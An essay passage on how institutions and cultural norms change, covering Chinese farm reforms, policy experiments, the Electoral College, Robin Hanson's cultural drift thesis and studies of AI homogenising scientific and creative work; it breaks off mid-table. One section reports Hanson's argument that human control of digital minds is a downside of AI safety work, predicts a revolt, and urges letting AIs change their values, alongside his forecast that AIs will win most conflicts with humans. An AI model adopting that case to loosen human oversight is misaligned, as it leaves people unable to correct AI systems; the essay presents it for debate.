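The usual name for such a burst is a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome. "Short" is relative to how long the results last. A decade can be a juncture if the resulting arrangement lasts a century, but not if the arrangement has been observed for only a year. Junctures are also specific to institutions, so a crisis may remake a country's political parties but leave its courts unchanged.

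A juncture doesn't have to end in change. Capoccia had earlier studied European democracies between the world wars, including some whose leaders made decisions that helped them survive a crisis. A historian who looked only at the democracies that collapsed could not tell which decisions mattered. The democracies that survived provide the comparison, as forgotten, quickly replaced standards would in a history of technology.

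Power matters more in the choice of institutions than it does in Arthur's model of adoption. Arthur once used the example of drivers who each pick a side of the road until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone joins it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that rulers often made the choice. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard across much of Europe. A government can commit a whole country in a day, without waiting for one option to build up a lead.

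The same shock can also push neighbouring societies in opposite directions. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells an example from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europeans, which made labour scarce and pushed up wages. In Western Europe workers gained power and feudalism weakened, while in Eastern Europe lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger. The speed of the shock can't explain the difference, because the plague moved fast everywhere. England's rulers also tried to cap wages, in 1349 and 1351, so part of the difference must lie in who could enforce such laws.

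### Why institutions are harder to replace than products

Institutions often depend on one another, so replacing one makes things worse unless others change with it. Suppose a country has strict job security, and its firms train workers in skills that only those firms need. Firms provide this training because workers stay, and workers accept narrow skills because their jobs are safe. Another country has easy dismissal and broad public schooling. If the first country copies only the dismissal law, its workers can lose their jobs while holding skills that no other employer wants. If it copies only the schooling, firms have less reason to offer their own training but still can't easily replace workers. This is the same problem the bus town had, except that different ministries may control the changes, so no single council can make them all.

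Institutions also give power to people who then defend them. The founders of the United Nations gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945, and all five must ratify any change to the UN Charter. A country whose seat reflects its standing in 1945 can therefore block a redesign that would remove it, whereas Sony could not veto shops' decisions to stop stocking Betamax.

These two obstacles call for different remedies. If institutions are hard to change only because they depend on each other, a government might pay for a coordinated change that leaves everyone better off. But better evidence may not help when the current rules protect the power of the people who would have to act on it.

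### Two reforms of Chinese farming

China reorganised its farms twice within thirty years, at very different speeds. In 1958 the Communist Party merged village cooperatives into people's communes, which pooled land, tools and labour. According to Gluckstein, a Marxist critic writing in 1960, the first trials began in Henan province in April and the mass campaign in July. By the end of September, 98.2 per cent of rural households belonged to 26,425 communes. Taiwan Today, published by the rival government in Taipei, gives the same number of communes and puts their membership at almost 122 million households, or about 4,600 per commune. Both sources probably relied on official Chinese figures, so their agreement doesn't confirm the count.

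The trial communes had therefore worked for at most one growing season before almost everyone else joined a commune, and most of the other communes had not yet grown a crop. Central guidance did little to restrain enthusiasts. In the text published by Foreign Languages Press, the leadership told officials not to encourage communes of more than 10,000 households for the moment, but not to oppose them either.

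*Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (2015) puts rural deaths in the famine that followed at between 16.5 and 45 million. In an earlier draft, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) estimated that food production in 1959 was 13 per cent lower than in 1958, but still almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. They also found that rural regions that produced more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the pattern in normal years.

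Their explanation is that the state took grain according to what it expected each region to produce, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short. Suppose one county expects 300 kilograms of grain per person and must hand over 100, while another expects 220 and must hand over 20, so each plans to keep 200. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected and the state still collects the full amount, the more productive county keeps 140 kilograms per person and the less productive one keeps 156.

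Household farming spread more slowly. In 1978 some villages in Anhui province, most famously Xiaogang, secretly divided their collective land among families, which central policy still banned. Each family owed a fixed quota of grain and could keep whatever else it grew. The central government partly consented in 1980 and endorsed the practice in 1982, according to Chen, Li and Zhu's *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*. Justin Yifu Lin's *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) gives the share of production teams, the small work groups inside communes, that had switched to household farming.

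| Year | Production teams using household farming |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 1% |
| 1980 | 14% |
| 1981 | 45% |
| 1982 | 80% |
| 1983 | 98% |

Lin found that farm output rose by about 42 per cent between 1978 and 1984, and credited household farming with nearly half of the rise. The state also raised the prices it paid for grain in 1979. Some scholars give more of the credit to irrigation and machinery from the collective period. Sun and Chen tested the reform's effect with provincial data for 1970 to 1987. They used earlier weather shocks to account for the fact that provinces did not adopt the reform at random, and still found a significant positive effect.

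Gaofeng Meng (2025), in *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change*, argues that the change came partly from villagers and partly from officials above them. Anhui's party secretary, Wan Li, protected the early trials when he could have stopped them. The last villages to change often had little choice. Jonathan Unger interviewed emigrants from 28 villages in the early 1980s and found that higher officials had decided how nearly all of those villages would farm.

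### Speed, uniformity and silence

The two reforms differed in much more than pace. The communes took away farmers' control over their land and labour, whereas household farming gave some of it back, and this alone could explain much of the difference in output. The CIA noted at the time that the communes were tied from the start to the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrial growth that also pulled workers off the land. Nobody knows how the communes would have done without that drive.

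The communes spread in months, so nearly everybody joined before anyone could know how they performed. Evaluating a change in farming takes at least one harvest, however fast the campaign. Household farming also spread very fast, from 14 to 80 per cent of teams in two years, but this rush came after farmers had seen several harvests.

Uniformity also did harm, and would have done so even if the communes had taken ten years to spread. Once 98 per cent of households were in communes, few neighbouring villages still farmed the old way, so people could not easily tell whether poor harvests were caused by the system or the weather. In 1980, by contrast, a county official in Anhui could compare adjacent villages under different rules in the same season.

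The worst harm probably came from suppressed feedback. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and later revised the figure to 200 million. Local officials had inflated their reports to please their superiors, who then demanded grain that did not exist. Gluckstein says the retreat from the original communes began in March or April 1959, less than a year after they were set up, so the leadership could change course quickly. But that summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap, and Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against people with similar views. The famine was at its worst the following year. If the 1959 harvest was large enough to prevent mass death, honest reports and lower quotas could have saved a great many people, even after a hasty start.

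Suppression also delayed the better solution. Anhui had let households farm their own plots in 1961, during the famine, and most of the province's production teams took part before Mao ended the practice in 1962. The villagers of 1978 were returning to an option that the leadership had kept forbidden for sixteen years, when the communes were no longer changing quickly.

### Many trials, one judge

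After 1978, China made local trials a regular part of government. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. A ministry would typically try a policy in a few places, often extend the trial in further rounds, and then either make the policy national or let it lapse. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years. About 54 per cent of the policies went national, so a trial did not guarantee national adoption.

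In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the trial sites were richer on average than the places left out, although the central planning commission had asked for representative sites. In about half of all experiments, the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' career incentives. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, and leaders with more to gain joined more experiments. When a new minister took office, provinces where the minister had once worked received 28.8 per cent more of that ministry's experiments.

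Local leaders also worked harder during a trial, raising spending in the relevant area by about 5 per cent. Spending elsewhere did not rise in the same way when the policy became national. The central government also did not fully allow for luck. If a trial county's income from land sales doubled in a year for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

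As a result, the trials greatly overestimated what policies could do. Effects on local economic growth were 74 per cent smaller outside the trial sites, so a policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in its trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. In one reform, which gave counties more control over their budgets, richer counties gained and poorer ones lost, and Wang and Yang estimate that the net effect across the country would have been zero. The early rounds took place mainly in richer counties, so a two-year trial would have made the reform look like a success. The government later extended the trial to poorer counties and never made the policy national.

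The version that Wang and Yang published in 2025 keeps all three findings, on site selection, extra effort and the central government's misreading of the results. The study doesn't show that China should have skipped the trials, because it doesn't compare them with having no trials and it leaves out local ideas that never won central backing. It does show that a society can run hundreds of experiments and still draw the wrong conclusions, a problem that more experiments in the same places would not have fixed.

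Local officials also supplied most of the ideas. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 per cent began locally. Cities were less likely to copy each other if their officials were competing for the same promotions. Chen, Li and Zhu (2025) found that the early adopters of bottom-up reforms were typically politically peripheral counties, and that these reforms worked mainly by raising productivity. Wang (2025) objected that their sample of the 25 most significant reforms may favour those that succeeded, although Chen, Li and Zhu say they included some that were later reversed or rejected.

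After 2013 Beijing tightened its control, so policies spread faster but local officials had less freedom to adapt or refuse them. According to Luo and colleagues, the average central directive reached nearly three times as many prefectures (administrative areas below the province) in its first three years as directives had before 2013, and local governments became twice as likely to copy the wording exactly. Promotion came to depend on prompt compliance instead of innovation. Industrial policies imposed from above suited local industries 18 to 22 per cent less well, and provinces with little wind built wind farms that could not pay for themselves. Luo and colleagues estimate that the costs of centralisation exceeded its benefits by more than four to one.

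### Did Europe gain from being divided?

China ran its experiments at many sites, but a single authority made the final decision on them. Some historians think Europe did better in the long run because it had many authorities making their own decisions. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that the Roman Empire contributed most to later growth by disappearing and never returning. Dynasties repeatedly reunited China, whereas no ruler reunited most of Europe for long. European states had to compete, and a bad decision by one ruler did not bind the rest.

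As with competing firms, a good idea is less likely to be rejected everywhere if several independent rulers can consider it. Columbus is the stock example. Portugal turned down his plan to sail west, but he eventually found a sponsor in Castile. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other court could pay for another fleet. The drawback of having many rulers is that one ruler's wise decision benefits only his own territory unless others copy it, whereas an emperor's benefits the whole empire at once.

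Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) explains how the copying happened. Europe was divided politically but fairly united intellectually. Scholars wrote to each other across borders in what they called the Republic of Letters, and printers in one country sold books that another had banned. Thinkers in trouble could move abroad. Pierre Bayle left France for Rotterdam in 1681, and John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic two years later. Like the partly connected groups that did well in laboratory experiments, Europe was divided enough to protect odd ideas but connected enough to spread good ones.

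The most serious objection is that European rulers competed mainly by fighting. The Thirty Years' War alone may have killed a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. If division gets credit for steam engines, it also deserves blame for these deaths. Competition also directed much ingenuity towards guns and fortresses.

The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Western Europe was politically divided from the fifth century, but for most of the next thousand years it was poorer and less inventive than China. Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) argues that China's richest regions kept up with Europe's until about 1800. Division that lasted thirteen centuries can't by itself explain a change that came only in the last few. Mokyr's version fits the timing better, because printing and the Republic of Letters arrived long after the division began, but it makes division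 only one of several causes.

Hindsight makes this history look tidier than it was, because historians know that Europe industrialised first and can easily search its past for whatever China lacked. India was also divided for long periods but did not industrialise first. There are perhaps half a dozen comparable regions, with hundreds of differences between them, so we can't tell how much division contributed. I find the argument plausible as an account of how good ideas survive hostile rulers, but weak as an explanation of why growth took off when it did.

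### A constitutional choice that lasted

American presidential elections show how a hurried choice can last longer than the reasons for it. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in the summer of 1787 voted more than once to let Congress choose the president. On 4 September, 13 days before the convention ended, a committee proposed the Electoral College, in which each state appoints electors who choose the president. The delegates did not plan for national parties, and in 1800 two candidates of the same party tied. The tie led to an amendment in 1804, but the basic system is still in use.

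The Electoral College's winner-takes-all rule, one of its best-known features, came later and wasn't planned. Nearly every state now gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state, but the Constitution doesn't require this. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson wrote that choosing electors by district would be best if every state did it, but that it was folly for some states to split their votes while others did not. Virginia switched to winner-takes-all that year, and by 1836 every state but South Carolina had done so. Each state had a good reason to follow the others, like the firms that chose the quick treatment in the earlier example.

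The Electoral College has survived because it is hard to change, so its survival doesn't show that it was a good choice. In 1969 the House of Representatives voted 338 to 70 to replace it with a direct popular vote. The proposal died in the Senate, where 54 senators voted to end debate and 36 voted against, short of the two-thirds needed. If the Senate had passed the amendment, three-quarters of the states would still have had to approve it.

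That doesn't make the Electoral College a poor choice either. Critics object that a candidate can win with fewer popular votes than an opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Defenders say it makes candidates seek support in more parts of the country and keeps disputes over close counts within a few states. They disagree partly about facts, but mostly about how much each consideration should count. Even people who regret the system today can't assume the delegates of 1787 made an avoidable mistake, because nobody had yet run a national election with modern parties.

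A better test is what voters do when switching becomes easy. New Zealand used to elect its parliament by first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. In 1993, 54 per cent of voters chose to replace it with a proportional system, and in 2011, 58 per cent voted to keep the new system. Also in 2011, Britain offered its voters a different alternative to first-past-the-post, and 68 per cent rejected it. Both countries had used first-past-the-post for generations before these referendums, so no one could have told from the rule's age which electorate wanted to replace it.

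### How fast is too fast?

These cases suggest measuring an institution's spread in rounds of evidence instead of years. The communes took over the countryside in less than one farming cycle, while household farming took about five, with most of its growth in two of them. For an electoral system, a round is an election, and parties may need several to adapt to the rules. New Zealand held five elections under its new system before the 2011 vote on whether to keep it. A constitution adopted in one summer can therefore be less hasty than one debated for ten years, if the first can be changed after a few elections and the second can't be amended.

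Nagar and Eaves predict that the faster AI improves, and the fewer countries have it, the more the world's institutions will diverge. If it improves slowly and spreads widely, governments will have time to learn from one another. By Mokyr's argument, divergence could be useful because there would be more kinds of institution to compare. But if the leading countries have far more computing power, money and expertise than the rest, they will resemble China's rich trial sites, and what works for them may not work elsewhere.

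## Does rapid cultural change explore, or only drift?

Voters in New Zealand could try two electoral systems and choose between them. Norms that nearly everyone in a society shares, such as what earns respect or how many children to have, are harder to compare this way. The economist Robin Hanson argues that these norms now change quickly without improving, which he calls cultural drift. If he is right, a society can constantly change its norms without searching for better ones.

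### Hanson's argument

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson starts from the idea that humans owe their success to copying one another. Copying improves a society only if people behave in different ways and the ways that work replace the ones that don't. Variety and selection therefore have to keep up with changes in the environment and with changes people make to their norms for unrelated reasons. He compares this to driving, where a driver who steers well enough at low speed may go off the road at a higher speed.

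A firm can try a new tool or a new way of running its warehouse without other firms having to change. If it works, they copy it. Hanson thinks this process is healthier than ever. But a person who breaks a shared norm faces disapproval, even if everybody would be better off without the norm, so people can learn little about the norm from one person's experience. They would have to compare whole societies to judge it. Hanson likens this to biology, where some traits vary within a species, while others define the species and improve mainly when one species replaces another.

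He says that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. War, famine and disease struck often, and neighbours soon replaced a culture whose norms served it badly. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single global elite culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Some of the resulting change is random, and some is a predictable slide back towards what comes naturally to humans, such as more leisure and less self-control.

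A calculation with invented numbers shows how these claims fit together. Suppose several cultures start with equally good norms, and so with equal scores. Each change to a culture's norms has a one-in-three chance of raising its score by a point and a two-in-three chance of lowering it by a point, because a random change to something that works usually makes it worse. Once a century, the culture with the highest score replaces the others, and its copies begin to diverge again.

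| Number of cultures | Points per century with one change each | Points per century with ten changes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 100 | +1.0 | +4.4 |

Faster change helps when there are a hundred cultures, because at least one will almost certainly have a run of good luck, but with only three it turns a small gain into a loss. If replacement also happened ten times as often, the three cultures would gain about 4 points a century. As with search and commitment, the result depends on relative speed, here how fast cultures change compared with how often they replace one another. The calculation assumes that norms can improve only through such replacement, which Hanson's critics dispute.

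### Moving without searching

A drifting society can reach better solutions than one stuck at a local optimum, but it doesn't keep them. The cautious council in the bus town tested every change to a single feature, rejected them all and stayed at a score of 60. A council that follows fashion would instead change one feature at random each year and keep the result, whether or not the service improved. In the long run it would spend equal time on all eight services, so its average score would be about 54, lower than the cautious council's. It would run the best service one year in eight on average, and abandon it the next year. Making these random changes every month would not alter the long-run average.

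The fashionable council discovers the service that scores 80, which the cautious one never does. Random changes can move a society away from a solution that beats its close alternatives but isn't the best available, as they do in simulated annealing. But simulated annealing becomes more selective as it runs. The fashionable council doesn't, so it needs a way to recognise and keep a good result.

### What falling birth rates show

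Hanson's main evidence is the worldwide fall in fertility. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he points out that healthy species don't shrink in times of peace and plenty, and he considers two explanations. Old habits may misfire in new surroundings, for example where pensions have replaced children as support in old age. Or selection between cultures may have weakened, so that misfires last longer and new ones accumulate. He asked five LLMs how much faster societies would correct the misfires if selection were as strong as it used to be. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. This figure deserves little weight because his question assumed that selection had weakened.

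Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped to found the study of cultural evolution, emphasise status in Walker's interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*. In a modernising society, people gain prestige through long education and salaried work, which delay having children. Others then copy the whole way of life of those who succeed, including their small families. Boyd says that in Fijian villages the most respected man used to be the best yam grower and is now the teacher or the policeman. Richerson adds that modern people spend more time with workmates and less with relatives, who are the ones who ask about plans for children.

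On this account, people are highly selective about whom they copy, but they choose people for their prestige rather than for how many children they have. Hanson accepts that people still copy elites but says that the markers of status have drifted. Both explanations can therefore be true. Copying high-status people would explain why births fell, and weak selection between cultures would explain why nothing has reversed the fall. Boyd would like someone to test whether city dwellers in ancient Rome or Tenochtitlan also had fewer children. Rival cultures still destroyed one another then, so if city dwellers did have fewer children, a decline could start without weaker selection. High urban death rates would complicate the test.

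Hanson projects that the world's population will fall, that innovation will then stop, and that insular religious groups such as the Amish will eventually take over. A group that doubles every twenty years grows about a thousandfold in two centuries, but only if its birth rate stays high throughout. Richerson notes that Mormon fertility has already fallen most of the way to the average, and that Hutterite families have gone from about seven children to five or six. The link between population and innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which is largely sympathetic to Hanson, expresses doubt that economic models can predict a collapse from population size alone. It quotes Boyd's view that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size, and Hanson's reply that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

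The poor record of deliberate attempts to raise birth rates gives Hanson's case some support. According to the University of Oxford's *Birthrates are down. That can be a sign of progress* (2026), countries have tried for decades without finding a policy that reliably works. Knowing about a problem is evidently not enough to fix it. However, as the title suggests, not everyone agrees that low fertility is a problem.

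### Is an adaptive norm a good one?

Hanson's reply to people who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive is that "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs those descendants to exist. Survival is therefore a condition for other goals, but the norms that survive are not necessarily good, since a group might spread faster because it treats outsiders cruelly.

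The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* extends this point. It argues that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should, so only someone who already held liberal values would regret the result. Hanson replied that people value things in their own culture that would disappear with it, and that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive. That is a fair reason to worry about drift, but it relies on values that are not part of Hanson's theory, much as the bus town's score relied on somebody's choice of weights.

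Norms can also be replaced without anyone dying. A reader of Hanson's *AI is Acceleration* objected that cultures change through persuasion and argument, and that premodern cultures can't have been so adaptive if modern culture displaced them. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) maintains that reason does not drive most of the rapid change in norms.

Reflection probably helps less when the evaluation lag, the time a norm's effects take to appear, is long. A norm about family size takes a generation to affect the workforce, and by then many of the people judging it have grown up with it. If norms change every ten years and their effects take thirty to appear, people will often drop a norm before they know what it did. They can still select norms by reflection, but with little evidence.

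### Would digital minds drift too?

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether AI systems as capable as people, or computer emulations of human brains, would solve the problem of cultural drift. He expects them to change faster in every way, in an economy that might double every few months, so he measures their drift and selection against that faster pace rather than calendar time.

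Selection would probably be much stronger among groups of digital minds. People could make new digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so unless regulation prevented it, competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Groups with bad norms could then fail as often as poor societies once did. Even if their members never suffered from disease, they could still run out of money to pay for computing.

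Hanson is unsure how much digital minds would vary in culture. Cheap communication would push them towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the transition to a digital economy differently. If digital minds inherit the human mix of caution and admiration for activists, he sees no reason for their natural rate of internal cultural drift to differ much from the human rate.

He then argues that tight human control could prolong the problem. If people effectively enslaved digital minds for fear that their values would diverge from human ones, the minds could not form separate cultures with their own norms. Without such cultures for selection to act on, the whole civilisation would keep drifting until the minds revolted. Hanson calls this a neglected downside of AI safety work. He thinks people should let digital minds change their values about as much as human descendants would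 have, even if the change happens much sooner.

The opposing worry is that selection for survival could produce minds that care about nothing humans value. Competition at subsistence wages would favour the minds that do the most work for the least money, whether or not they are kind, curious or happy. Hanson's own forecasts in *AI is Acceleration* give reason for concern. He expects AI systems to change their values and win most conflicts with humans, as descendants have usually done with their ancestors, and he expects human wages to fall below what a human needs to live on. Human control might slow the return of selection, but it could also give people some say in what gets selected. Whether someone accepts Hanson's trade will depend on whether they fear drift or bad selection more.

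### When a useful habit slows the group

Selection can also fail when it works well but at the wrong level. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models three types of people learning skills. "Complement" users ask generative AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, "substitute" users let the AI produce most of the result, and the third type uses no AI.

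In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is *z*. Most people fall short, by an amount that depends on the learning error *α*, but their results vary, with a spread set by *β*. Zhong and colleagues use a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, called a Gumbel distribution, for which

average learner = *z* − *α* + 0.58*β*

best of *N* learners = *z* − *α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.58)

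The best learner becomes the person whom the next generation copies, so a group improves only if its best learner beats *z*. Variation matters far more to the best result than to the average one. Both uses of AI reduce error and variation, but substitution reduces them more. In one comparison, complement users have 20 per cent less error and 5 per cent less variation, while substitute users have 50 per cent less of each. With invented starting values of *α* = 10 and *β* = 2, a group of 1,000 would get these results:

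| Everyone in the group uses | Average learner, compared with *z* | Best learner, compared with *z* |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −8.8 | +5.0 |
| AI as a complement | −6.9 | +6.2 |
| AI as a substitute | −4.4 | +2.5 |

People who use AI as a substitute do best on average, but a group of them improves less than half as fast as a group of people who use it as a complement. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, the population that adopted substitution led at first, but the one that adopted complementary use overtook it after 18 generations.

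People in the model also copy one another's way of using AI, and they are more likely to copy someone more skilled. In a mixed population, everyone learns from the same top performer, so everyone benefits from complement users' occasional brilliant results. Substitute users also make smaller errors, so substitution drives out both alternatives. March's slow learners had the same problem as complement users, because most of the gains they produced went to fast learners.

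Firm boundaries between groups can reverse this. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups: one without AI, one in which a tenth of members used AI as a complement, and one in which a tenth used it as a substitute. In one run, where 85 per cent of encounters took place within groups, complementary use spread through the whole population, whereas substitution won when there were no boundaries. The boundaries gave the complementary group time to pull ahead before substitute users could take it over, and people in other groups then copied its more skilled members. In a wider set of runs with different settings, complementary use won only when more than about 90 per cent of encounters were within groups.

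That is a strict boundary, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* makes a similar point about real communities, whose children tend to join the wider culture unless the group is very insular. According to Richerson, for example, some Amish people work in factories whose owners agree to hire only Amish workers. But boundaries keep out good ideas as well as harmful habits, and Hanson expects that splitting the world into small insular groups would greatly slow innovation.

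Substitution is not always worse for a group either. If *β* were 0.5 in the example, even the best learner would fall short of *z* in all three cases, and the substitute users would lose the least ground. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support and that AI might speed up each round of learning enough for a culture to advance far before progress stalls. They also assume a single AI system with fixed effects, whereas people may combine several. Their warning applies only if using AI in practice reduces variety enough to outweigh the help it gives each person.

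## Has AI use so far narrowed what people try?

On average, people who use AI produce somewhat more similar work than people who don't. Researchers call this homogenisation, which means that what a group produces or believes becomes less varied, even if each member's own work improves. It is much less certain that homogenisation has made anyone settle on a poor answer. Few studies have looked for that, and in some settings people tried more unusual things after AI arrived.

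### Forty-five years of scientific papers

The largest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, they trained a language model on titles and abstracts, starting with articles from well-known AI journals and conferences. They compared its classifications with those of human experts on a sample of papers, and it scored 0.875 on a scale that penalises both false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

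Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Part of the gap in output may arise because scientists who publish more have more chances to publish an AI paper and so be counted as users. If each paper had a 1 per cent chance of involving AI, a scientist with five papers would have a 5 per cent chance of being counted as a user, and one with fifty papers a 39 per cent chance. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

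To measure the range of subjects the papers covered, the researchers turned each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They randomly drew 1,000 AI papers from a field, found their average position, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Because only the farthest paper counts, a single outlier can increase a sample's distance, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which tracked how evenly papers spread across topics.

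Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But their test compares AI papers with other papers, which doesn't show what scientists would have studied without AI. Adding a cluster of AI papers to the literature narrows the range of topics only if scientists give up other work to write them, and over the whole period fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI. The rewards for using AI could draw scientists away from other topics, but the 4.63 per cent figure doesn't show how many have moved.

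The study suggests that scientists would move towards areas with plentiful data, because they used AI most there. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference to AI use. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little data, so they could be neglected. This fits March's argument, because an area with plenty of data offers quick and fairly certain returns.

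Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who build on the same paper engage less with one another when that paper used AI. Their papers cite each other 22 per cent less often, so a group that would otherwise have had nine such citations would have about seven. Papers that share a source but don't cite each other usually lie farther apart than papers that do, but the closest such pairs are much closer together. Some scientists may therefore be doing nearly the same work without knowing it, like the firms that repeat failures their rivals didn't disclose.

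Hardly any of this evidence concerns chatbots, because the generative AI era, which Hao and colleagues date from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, covers little more than two of the 45 years. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising images. Both learn from datasets, which is consistent with the shift towards data-rich topics. A chatbot can help a scientist who has no dataset, so its effect could be different. Results for the generative years looked similar, but Hao and colleagues call that analysis preliminary. Their method would also miss a scientist who used a chatbot to think of a hypothesis and didn't mention it.

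They suggest that concentrating on the same developments could leave science stuck on "local maxima" of explanation and prediction. That fear is reasonable on a rugged landscape, but the study measures only where scientists worked, not whether the explanations they neglected were better.

### Novel papers that resemble each other

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* They compared about 698,000 AI papers from 2004 to 2024 with about 430,000 others. To measure novelty, they checked whether a paper cited journals that scientists rarely cite together and whether it introduced a phrase that later papers reused. After adjustment for differences such as field, year and number of authors, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of references.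 They were also 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase, although without the adjustments they were slightly less likely.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the result for references may be partly or even largely mechanical when scientists simply apply an existing AI tool. A biologist who uses an image-recognition program on cells has to cite both computer science and biology, whether or not the idea is original. Of the AI papers, these had the most unusual references but were the least likely to introduce new phrases. Papers that adapted an AI model to a particular scientific problem were more likely to introduce new phrases, which is harder to explain as a mechanical effect.

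The two studies can both be right. Ding and colleagues measure how far scientists move from established combinations, whereas Hao and colleagues measure how far scientists are from one another. If a thousand biologists applied the same image-recognition program to their cells, each paper could count as novel on the first measure, because biologists seldom cite that combination of journals, yet the papers would be close together on the second. For a society trying to avoid a local optimum, the distance between scientists matters more, because they can all leave an old approach for the same new one.

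Evidence about chatbots in science is only starting to appear. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) report a study of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who adopted LLMs increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent, depending on their field and background. They see no matching gain in novelty, but the studies they cite for this date from 2023 or earlier, too soon to show the effect of chatbots. Ding and colleagues mention more direct evidence that grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health that used AI were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If this finding holds up, funders may be rewarding work that narrows what researchers try.

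### What happens when people create with AI

Experimenters can decide who uses AI, so they can separate AI's effect from the habits of people who choose to use it. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received plot ideas from generative AI wrote more creative stories, but those stories were more similar to one another.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper with the same number of studies and results, reports an average increase of 0.334 standard deviations. If both groups' similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from AI users would be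 higher than one from non-users about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found an effect of 0.863 standard deviations, which on the same assumptions would raise the 59 per cent figure to 73 per cent. But it included only six results from four studies, and its uncertainty range was about 0.4 to 1.3. The newer estimate uses ten times as many results and is probably more reliable.

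De Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenisation when the task restricted what counted as a good answer than when people could say almost anything. Most practical problems have such restrictions, so the small average effect across all tasks may understate the effect on practical problems. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas AI systems produce alone are also less varied than people's, so the narrowing presumably begins with the AI's suggestions.

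The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, De Rooij and Biskjaer told PsyPost that it resembled fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. But a popular AI model can show similar examples to many people at once. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compares 372,793 application essays submitted to four American universities before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used a wider range of words but a narrower range of ideas and themes. The study compares periods rather than known AI users, so other changes may have contributed. In 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, which changed what some applicants had reason to write about.

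Less variety doesn't always make a group worse at finding good answers, because AI may also improve each attempt or allow more of them. Suppose the fifty independent attempts in the earlier example, each with a 5 per cent chance, are made by fifty different teams, and AI raises each team's chance to 7 per cent but leads half the teams to duplicate the others' work.

| | Different attempts | Chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
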